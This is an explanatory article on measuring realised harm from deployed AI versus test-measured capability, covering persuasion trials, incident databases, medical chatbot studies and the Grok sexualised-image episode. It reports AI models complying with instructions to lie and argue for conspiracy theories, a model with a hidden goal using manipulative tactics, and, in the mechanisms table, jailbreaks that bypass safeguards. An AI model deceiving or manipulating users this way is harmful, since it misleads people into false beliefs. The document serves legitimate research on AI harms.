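# Measuring whether AI causes harm after deployment, as distinct from whether it could

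## What separates a harmful capability from a harm that occurs?

In safety evaluations, AI developers and outside researchers test new AI models for abilities that could hurt people, such as writing malicious software or talking someone into a false belief. Most of these tests take place under controlled conditions, often before release, and they establish what a model can do. Whether people are harmed once a model is in everyday use is a separate question, which researchers study through experiments on human participants, field studies, databases of reported incidents, and records of how people use deployed systems. Tests of ability are useful because a model cannot do harm with an ability it lacks, but it is a mistake to treat a high score as an estimate of damage.

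Persuasion illustrates the gap between a harmful capability and a harm that occurs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. With the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people who heard the case for their theory raised their belief in it by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot supplied invented evidence.

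GPT-4o can argue people into false beliefs, but more has to happen before anyone is harmed that way outside a laboratory. Someone has to instruct the model to mislead, or the model has to do it unprompted, and people have to get into such a conversation. The belief then has to outlast the conversation, and the believer, or someone the believer talks to, has to act on it and lose something they would otherwise have kept. Costello and colleagues arranged the instruction and the conversation themselves. They cut off the later steps by putting each misled participant straight into a second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims and after which the chemtrails participant finished at 10.

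### From capability to realised harm

A *harmful capability* is something a model can do, under test conditions, that could cause harm. The 11.9-point shift is a measure of one such capability. Costello and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It moved people by 13.6 points, and the difference between the two results is small enough to be due to chance.

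*Propensity* is how often a model shows a harmful behaviour in a given setting. A model can be capable of a behaviour but rarely show it. When the same researchers told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 97%, 94% and 88% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 complied in 21.4%. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief among the people assigned to it fell by 14.0 points. It presumably also has the skill to persuade people that such theories are true, but rarely used that skill. These rates are for models instructed to mislead, and don't show how often the same models mislead someone who asks an ordinary question. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, states that researchers need to assess propensities to judge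 how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm.

*Exposure* is the opportunity for harm to occur. For a misleading message, it is the number of people who receive it. Researchers can easily overestimate exposure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot instructed to slip in arguments about universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. They expected nearly everyone to encounter the topic at least once, but only 60% had after eight weeks.

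*Efficacy* is how much a message or conversation changes the recipient's beliefs or actions. Frequent attempts to manipulate people are not necessarily effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured the frequency of attempts and their efficacy separately in nine studies with 10,101 people. In the studies on public policy, the model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of its replies when it had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when it also had explicit instructions to manipulate. The extra manipulation made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds.

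In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, the cases for and against a conspiracy theory moved belief by similar amounts on average, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against. Of that group, 16% shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. Any count of "changed minds" therefore depends on how large a shift qualifies.

*Persistence* is how much of an effect remains after days, weeks or months. Costello and colleagues could not observe it for the false beliefs they induced, because research ethics required them to correct those beliefs immediately.

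*Spread* is the passing of a message or belief from the people first reached to others. People can apparently come to believe a theory and still hesitate to endorse it publicly. Costello and colleagues had 1,272 participants write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to one of the four newer models, and state how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published the posts. Claude, Grok and Gemini had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people ready to post in favour of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

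*Realised harm* is a loss or injury that has occurred and would have been smaller or absent without the AI system. This definition leaves out what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, the wrong of bypassing someone's capacity to reason. They distinguish it from outcome harm, which depends on whether a person changes a belief or an action to their own detriment. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, so the frequency of attempts is already a measure of harm. This is a coherent position about when a system wrongs someone, but it does not help with counting losses, which requires information about outcomes.

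### Hazards, incidents and what would have happened anyway

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has drawn a line between potential and actual harm so that regulators in different countries can use the same words. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly ..." any of the following:

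- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A false belief is not on the list of harms that make an event an incident, unless one reads "harm to communities" very broadly. If a chatbot persuades someone that a vaccine is poison, the conversation is a hazard, and it becomes part of an incident when the person skips the vaccine and falls ill.

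Even then, somebody has to establish that the chatbot led to the illness, since the person might have refused the vaccine anyway. Every database of AI incidents has this difficulty. A claim of harm is always a comparison with a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the AI system, and the comparison can change the verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written political propaganda had an effect of 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. On those figures, a propagandist who replaces human writers with a model does no extra damage per reader. The model could still make things worse by making propaganda cheaper and therefore more plentiful, but then the added harm comes through exposure, and Bengio and colleagues point out that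 getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

Researchers' choice of comparison can determine whether an AI system appears to increase or reduce an effect. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with their model to static information cards that leaned the same way. In their health studies, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The same conversations might well have looked persuasive if compared with no information at all. In research on weapons and cyberattacks, this kind of comparison is called an uplift study, which measures how people perform a task with an AI system relative to a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

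Nobody can observe a person's counterfactual, so researchers usually substitute a *randomised experiment*, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. This makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment, apart from random variation. The people who do not receive the treatment form the *control group* and stand in for the counterfactual. Velez and colleagues randomised 3,160 people, and their control group used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. Costello and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot argued for or against, but they had no group that heard neither. Their 11.9-point figure compares the same people before and after the conversation. They defend this comparison by citing earlier studies with the same method, in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated barely changed their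 belief.

The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely answers vary, and researchers use it as a common unit for effects measured on different scales. The 11.9-point shift equals 1.03 SD, which implies that one SD was about 11.5 points. That is a narrow spread, as expected when all the participants had picked a theory they were unsure about. In a population with an SD of 30 points, the same shift would be 0.4 SD, so an effect in SD units partly reflects who took part. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval for the 11.9-point shift is 10.3 to 13.4 points. For the eight weeks of hidden arguments in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the estimate is 0.034 SD, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The true effect could be zero or twice the estimate, but a large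 effect is hard to reconcile with those data.

### The steps as a product

The steps between a capability and a harm can be set out as a multiplication:

*total harm = people using the system × share exposed × share of those whose belief changes × share in whom the change lasts × multiplier for spread × harm per changed belief*

Capability affects the result indirectly, by limiting how many beliefs can change, but is not itself a factor. Propensity affects the share of users exposed, since a user sees a misleading message only if the model produces one. The multiplier for spread is 1 if nobody passes the belief on, and 1.5 if every two lasting converts produce one more. The last factor can be zero because many false beliefs harm nobody.

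Ranking AI systems by persuasive power can mislead. Suppose two systems have one million users each. System A is very persuasive, but few users ever have the relevant conversation with it. System B is only weakly persuasive, but it raises the subject with most of its users, so it could change more people's minds.

| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
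| Share exposed | 1% | 60% |
| People exposed | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Beliefs changed per 100 exposed | 20 | 1 |
| People whose belief changes | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A laboratory test would rate System A twenty times as persuasive as System B, but B changes three times as many minds. Suppose the change lasts in 80% of the people A persuades and 20% of those B persuades. Then A leaves 1,600 lasting false beliefs and B leaves 1,200, which reverses the order again, so nobody can tell from any single row which system is worse.

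Safety engineers have long reasoned this way, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of the copyright-related requests in a benchmark (a standard set of scored test questions) of harmful requests. The paper assumes a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year, about 1% of them adversarial, which gives about 216 failures. If 0.2% of infringements end in litigation, with average damages of $31,591, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. This deliberately rough estimate rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for a very large platform, or for damages at the severe end of the range, while the benchmark score stays at 0.6%.

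Yu and colleagues' estimate for teenagers who seek mental-health advice is closer to the invented example. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues put the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5, mainly because they assume that 59% of these teenagers use the first model's platform and 3% use the second's. They call this an indicator for setting priorities, and it does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

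The product is an aid to accounting, but it is exact only if each share is measured among the people who passed the previous step, and real data seldom meet that condition. In practice, researchers multiply exposure from usage records by efficacy from an experiment on volunteers. This works if the people exposed resemble the volunteers. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than others, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

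The error can be large. Another invented population of one million is half heavy users and half light users. Among heavy users, 90% are exposed, and 5% of those exposed change their minds. Among light users, 10% are exposed, and 25% of those exposed change their minds. Multiplying the average exposure of 50% by the average efficacy of 15% gives an estimate of 75,000 changed minds, but adding the two groups gives 22,500 plus 12,500, or 35,000. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two quantities, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is negative because heavy users are more likely to see the message but less likely to be persuaded by it.

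The factors can also affect one another. A chatbot that pushes a subject openly may persuade more of the people it reaches, but Velez and colleagues warn that raising a topic unprompted risks detection, after which people use the chatbot less. Increasing efficacy may therefore reduce exposure. Efficacy may also be lower in ordinary use than in the experiment. Multiplying the factors can still be useful, but if they come from separate studies, the result cannot be trusted to better than an order of magnitude.

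### Three layers of evaluation

The standard version of this distinction in AI evaluation comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of dissatisfaction with checking components one by one. A complex system can fail even when every part passes its own test, because of how parts and people interact. The paper's framework therefore has three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last.

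The first layer, capability, covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. The second, human interaction, covers what happens to people who use the system, including whether they rely on it too much and whether it works equally well for different groups. The third, systemic impact, covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation. Capability tests can indicate whether a system tends to produce factual errors. Finding out whether those errors deceive anyone requires studies of people, because the answer depends on who is using the system and how clearly the application labels synthetic content. Whether public knowledge suffers depends partly on whether there are institutions that check facts.

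Among the factors of the product, propensity belongs to the first layer, efficacy and persistence to the second, and spread to the third. Exposure belongs to both the second and third, because how people use a system is a matter of interaction and how widely they adopt it is a matter of the whole society. The framework also allows for harms that the product handles badly. Weidinger and colleagues mention effects that are too small to detect in any one user but visible across a population, and effects that arise only because so many people use the same system, such as growing sameness in what people write.

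Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI known to them and their reviewers up to 10 October 2023, and sorted the evaluations by layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary by Weidinger and Isaac (2023) for Google DeepMind, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues do not claim that the collection was complete, and the count gives a small set of test questions the same weight as a long field study, but the imbalance is too large for either limitation to explain.

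Later surveys divide the field differently, so none of them directly updates the 85.6% figure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on a single isolated exchange with the model and 79% reduced safety to a pass/fail rate. But benchmarks are almost by nature capability tests, so a survey of them will find few studies of people. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. It covered only properties of the model itself, such as bias in its outputs, and excluded effects on people and society.

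The presence of people in a test also does not determine which layer the test belongs to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that safety evaluations involving humans typically use them as raters. Google, for example, had experts judge its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This exercise could not show what someone with bad intentions would have managed to do with the answers.

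*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a newer count. It covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on the stages before deployment. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to access, because the companies hold the records of what deployed systems do and outside researchers mostly cannot see them.

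## Do capability tests predict which systems cause harm?

Capability scores are not a good guide to harm, so the concentration of research on capability matters more than it otherwise would. There are plenty of exceptions in both directions to the idea that higher scores mean more harm. Very simple systems have caused people to lose their visas and home care, while models with excellent test scores have failed to pass their knowledge on to users.

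### Harm from simple systems

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses involving algorithms, has gathered more than 1,200 incidents from journalists' reports since November 2020. Hoffmann (2025) used the database to study how AI systems cause harm in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth. Because those incidents were not chosen at random, Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 to check that the mechanisms still fitted.

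| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that "undress" people in photographs |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a commercial voice generator |
| Attack | Someone subverts the system | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
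| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge do not catch an error | Reviewers largely went along with software that flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police out so often that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

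AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to cause harm, because outsiders can rarely see which model was involved.

Hoffmann concludes that "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The sample does not really support a claim about correlation, because Hoffmann gave the systems no capability scores and calculated no coefficient. The argument rests on examples of single-purpose systems that did serious damage. The English-test software could only compare voices, yet the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on its results. Cases like this prove that a system can cause harm without being very capable, but they do not establish how harm varies with capability. That requires knowing how many systems of each kind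 are in use, including those that never hurt anyone.

Suppose 90 of 900 simple systems and 30 of 100 advanced ones cause an incident. Three quarters of the incidents then come from simple systems, but an advanced system is three times as likely to cause one. Someone who saw only a database of incidents could not tell this situation from one in which capability makes no difference. The database is also biased, as Hoffmann acknowledges, because journalists favour striking events and topics already in the news.

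A single correlation across all six mechanisms might not mean much, because capability may affect them in opposite directions. More capability should make AI failures rarer, since these happen when a system cannot do its job reliably. It probably makes misuse more common, since a model that does many things well can serve many bad purposes. Hoffmann notes that malicious misuse in the database more often involves general-purpose models than specialised ones. Together, these effects could produce a correlation near zero even if capability strongly affected both failures and misuse. The sample does support Hoffmann's more modest claim, elsewhere in the report, that a system's tendency to do harm "is not always tied to its capabilities".

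### Medical knowledge that did not reach users

A model can score highly on tests and still fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

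When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action.

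Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the models' knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users' final answers then included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were not much good at picking out the correct suggestions.

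Standard tests would not have predicted any of this. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a second language model, a cheap substitute that many developers would like to rely on. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results varied much less than people's, and they identified conditions well in different scenarios than people did.

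The trial is limited as evidence about harm. Its participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or panic. The three models date from April and May 2024, and participants used them between August and October of that year. They are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. It is unclear whether the gap between model and user has narrowed, and Bean and colleagues say that higher benchmark scores might only make it more noticeable.

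*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group, so the model's ability did carry over to its users. Medical students presumably know which details to report and can recognise a good suggestion, both of which the British participants had trouble with. Together, the two trials suggest that models with the same test score can help some groups of users a lot and others not at all.

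*SymptomAI* (2026), a much larger study of the general public, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. Some versions ask follow-up questions, which might bring out symptoms that users fail to mention, the first loss that Bean and colleagues found. But every group talked to a chatbot, and the main outcome is the accuracy of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so the study cannot establish whether people end up better off than they would with a search engine.

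*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a test, without any users, of a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, under 16 sets of conditions, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That is a worrying failure of capability, but how much harm follows depends on how people respond to the advice. Some would call an ambulance anyway, while others who would otherwise have gone to hospital might not go because of it.

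### Millions of images from an old technique

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has a public account on Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 xAI let it edit images. Anyone could reply to another person's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the *New York Times*. A large share showed women, and some showed children, in bikinis or underwear or in sexual poses.

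Grok made too many images to inspect by hand, so researchers classified some of them and scaled up the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days. An AI tool classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which gives a total of roughly three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales to about 23,000. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They estimated a minimum of 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

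Sampling error explains almost none of the difference. With a random sample of 20,000, the 65% is accurate to within one percentage point, and even the 101 images of children give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Definitions matter far more. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH also did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a text description. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the AI-detection company Copyleaks looked specifically for non-consensual images and found about one a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching, which it called a conservative estimate. The CCDH total works out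 at 190 a minute. The two figures cover different days and different portions of the output, but a gap that wide is a reason not to quote three million as the number of photographs of real people that Grok altered without consent.

Whatever the exact number, this was realised harm and not only a hazard. The victim is wronged, and often distressed, as soon as the picture is public, even if nobody's beliefs change and no third person acts. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats the images as a direct harm to the rights and dignity of the people in them. It also describes all three million as non-consensual, which goes beyond what the CCDH's method can support.

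The technique was already old at the time of the episode. Hoffmann, writing before it, dates image generators to about 2017 and links the surge in pornographic incidents to the wider availability of "nudify" apps, not to any new capability. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain pictures of the target, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply replaced all of these steps, and the target's photograph was usually already on the platform. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any purpose and found that 97.5% of the people who called on it in a reply were responding to someone else's post.

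Events on X come close to a natural experiment on the effect of access. The editing tool was available before Musk's post, and output rose fourteenfold once millions of people had heard of it. X restricted image generation to paying users around 8 January and blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing about a week later. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10%. Grok had not lost the capability, since its own app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the novelty was wearing off at the same time and some of the abuse may have moved to the app, where nobody outside xAI can count it.

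Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Of 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image, an AI model flagged 2,643 as cases where Grok had fulfilled an explicit request for sexualised imagery of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all the conversations. Comparing this figure with the CCDH's 65% would not show how much changed, because the CCDH used a much broader definition and counted images instead of conversations. The reviewer also rejected 42% of the flagged cases, which suggests that totals based on an AI classifier alone may be unreliable.

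Fontana and colleagues traced the confirmed cases of abuse to 839 users, and 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56.2% of the cases. No test of Grok's image editing could have shown how many such people were on X or how often they would reoffend.

### Harms that build up over many conversations

Most existing measures would miss what went wrong in the medical trial and the Grok episode. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 800 measures that computing researchers have proposed for judging AI systems against ethical principles. Most assess a model or its outputs, and few account for how the parts of a system affect one another. The measures cluster around four of the review's eleven principles: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. Many also lack guidance on where to set a threshold, so users cannot tell whether a result is acceptable.

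For some harms, testing more outputs would not help. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that certain harms develop only through repeated interaction. They give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety test, but the student may come to depend on the companion emotionally and let it shape decisions. They suggest that a slight bias can compound with repeated exposure, that attachment can grow from individually harmless replies, and that some model behaviours appear only after a few turns of conversation.

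Ibrahim and colleagues also object that standard tests assume a single typical user, although models adapt to the person they are talking to, and that the tests measure the wrong thing. Reading a text is enough to judge whether it is toxic, but not whether it succeeds in manipulating people, and Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative behaviour does not consistently predict success. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance how they expect a model's behaviour to affect people, then measure beliefs, feelings and actions over time. Once experiments have confirmed such a link, developers can return to simpler tests of outputs, because they then know how the scores relate to effects on users.

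This argument is mainly about what could go wrong, and it is stronger as a criticism of existing tests than as evidence that harm is accumulating. Repetition does not guarantee a growing effect. Velez and colleagues exposed people to eight weeks of hidden political arguments and found hardly any change in their views. Emotional dependence may well behave differently from opinions about economic policy, but a capability test that takes an afternoon can't establish that, because researchers would have to follow users for months.

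### Where capability does set a limit

Capability tests still help predict harms that require an AI system to do something difficult. If a model cannot help anyone plan a biological attack, it will not contribute to one, however many people use it. Hoffmann concludes that capability and harm are weakly correlated, but accepts that an assessment of misuse has to establish whether a model can perform a malicious task, how well, and how much it adds to existing methods. Capability tests are most useful where a lack of skill holds would-be attackers back, as with biological weapons or intrusions into well-defended computer networks. Because a single successful attack of this kind could be disastrous, developers judge severe harms largely by capability.

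Persuasion is a less clear case. A model that cannot shift beliefs in a laboratory, when openly instructed to persuade a willing participant, will probably not do so in a passing remark, though small effects might still add up across many people. Low capability sets no similar upper limit on AI failures, poor oversight or integration harm. The Arkansas algorithm did damage because it was bad at its task, so a low score would have been a reason for more concern.

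Even for misuse, the limit depends on the quality of the test. Testers will set it too low if they fail to draw out everything a model can do, or if they examine the model alone when its users can give it search tools or combine it with their own expertise. The limit also applies only to what a system can do on each occasion, not to the number of occasions. Before image generators existed, a test could have ruled out anything like the Grok episode. Once the ability was common, testing it further did not help predict whether people would make thousands of pictures or millions, because that depended on xAI's decision to make the tool available in replies to other people's photographs.

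## How do experiments measure whether an AI changed someone's beliefs?

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they rely on what people say and do. In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to a persuasive AI or join a control group, and afterward everyone rates the statement again. Some experiments also let participants act on the belief, for instance by donating money, and in a few, researchers contact them again weeks or months later.

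*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older framework that separates four kinds of validity. Statistical conclusion validity means the result is more than chance, and internal validity means the treatment caused it. Construct validity means the measure captures what the researchers think it does, and external validity means the result holds for other people and settings. Large persuasion experiments usually do well on the first two. It is harder to be sure that a rating reflects a belief, or that a paid participant behaves like an ordinary user.

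### Why researchers ask twice

People disagree a great deal before an experiment starts, and these differences can drown out an effect of a few points. Asking for a rating at the start lets researchers remove much of the variation. In its simplest form, they fit the equation

*final rating = constant + b × first rating + effect × group + error*

where *group* is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive AI and 0 for the control group. If *r* is the correlation between first and final ratings, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8 this is 36%, so 360 people give about the same precision as 1,000 would without the first rating.

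In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a longer version of this equation, with terms for the issue, the persuader and the participant. They also averaged the answers to three questions on each issue, to make the result depend less on any one question's wording.

Asking people to rate their belief before they use the AI draws their attention to the topic and may make them want to look consistent. But without that first rating, researchers could not tell someone who changed sides from someone who agreed all along.

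A person's rating can change between the first and second measurement even if the AI had no effect. Someone who answers 45 may answer 52 15 minutes later for no particular reason, and people who start near the end of a scale tend to give a milder answer the second time. Both happen in the control group too, so researchers compare the two groups' final ratings instead of relying on each person's change.

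### What the control group does

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their control group a placebo conversation, in which GPT-4o chatted about a neutral, non-political subject. Like the treatment group, these participants spent time with an AI, typed messages and answered the same questions twice, so the remaining difference was whether the AI tried to persuade them. This is the right comparison for testing whether a persuasive conversation has any effect, but it doesn't show whether a leaflet would have worked just as well.

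Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI with a leaflet, in the form of information cards. A difference of zero in their studies could therefore mean that neither persuaded anyone, or that both persuaded a lot of people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the researchers behind the expert comparison, lets readers see how much the choice matters. Participants in the UK each talked to one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned position. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on the study, reports that there were 707 positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

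In one study, people who talked with a persuasive AI moved an average of 9.4 points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. A static written message moved people by about 6.1 points. The measured effect of the AI therefore depends on the alternative, and was a little over 3 points compared with the written message.

### Participants who guess the purpose or leave early

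Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and may answer accordingly. A placebo conversation does not remove this problem, because people who chatted about something unrelated have no reason to think anyone wants them to change their answer.

Akbulut and colleagues used cover stories. They told participants in the finance studies that they were testing an investment platform, and they presented the public policy cards as summaries of search results. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. If some participants wanted to please the researchers, that should have inflated the results for AI and human persuaders to a similar degree. The difference between the two is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

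Participants who guess a study's purpose may also resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which warning some participants about AI persuasion reduced the persuasive effect by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Guessing the purpose could therefore bias a result in either direction, so researchers cannot correct for it just by lowering their estimate.

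Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they stay similar only if the same sorts of people drop out of each. If people annoyed by the AI's arguments leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group would have been. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who left before the conversation began, which does not bias the comparison because the conversation cannot have caused them to leave. Between 3.5% and 5.0% left later. In two of the four experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and placebo groups than out of the groups with human persuaders.

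To check whether unequal dropout could explain the results, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. Suppose 97% of the AI group and 94% of the human group finish. About 3% of the finishers in the AI group would then have dropped out if they had talked to a human. Nobody knows which ones, so the researchers assume the worst case by removing the 3% with the highest final ratings, then recalculate the difference. The AI still had an advantage after this adjustment.

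### What an average hides

Very different changes in people's beliefs can produce the same average, even when that average is measured perfectly. In each row of this invented example, 100 people start at 40, slightly opposed to the AI's position.

| What happens to the 100 people | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| All move from 40 to 46 | +6 | 0 |
| 15 move to 80 and 85 stay at 40 | +6 | 15 |
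| 45 move to 60, 15 fall to 20 and 40 stay at 40 | +6 | 45 |

The average change can also be zero when everyone's views have shifted. If a chatbot tells people what they already think, support for a policy may fall from 30 to 20 among opponents and rise from 70 to 80 among supporters. The mean stays at 50 while the group becomes more divided.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, recommend measuring *belief switches* separately from *belief shifts*. A switch means that a person changes sides, while a shift is how far their conviction moves towards or away from the AI's position. They sort participants' responses into five types: flip, reinforcement, weakening, unchanged, and deviation (moving against the AI).

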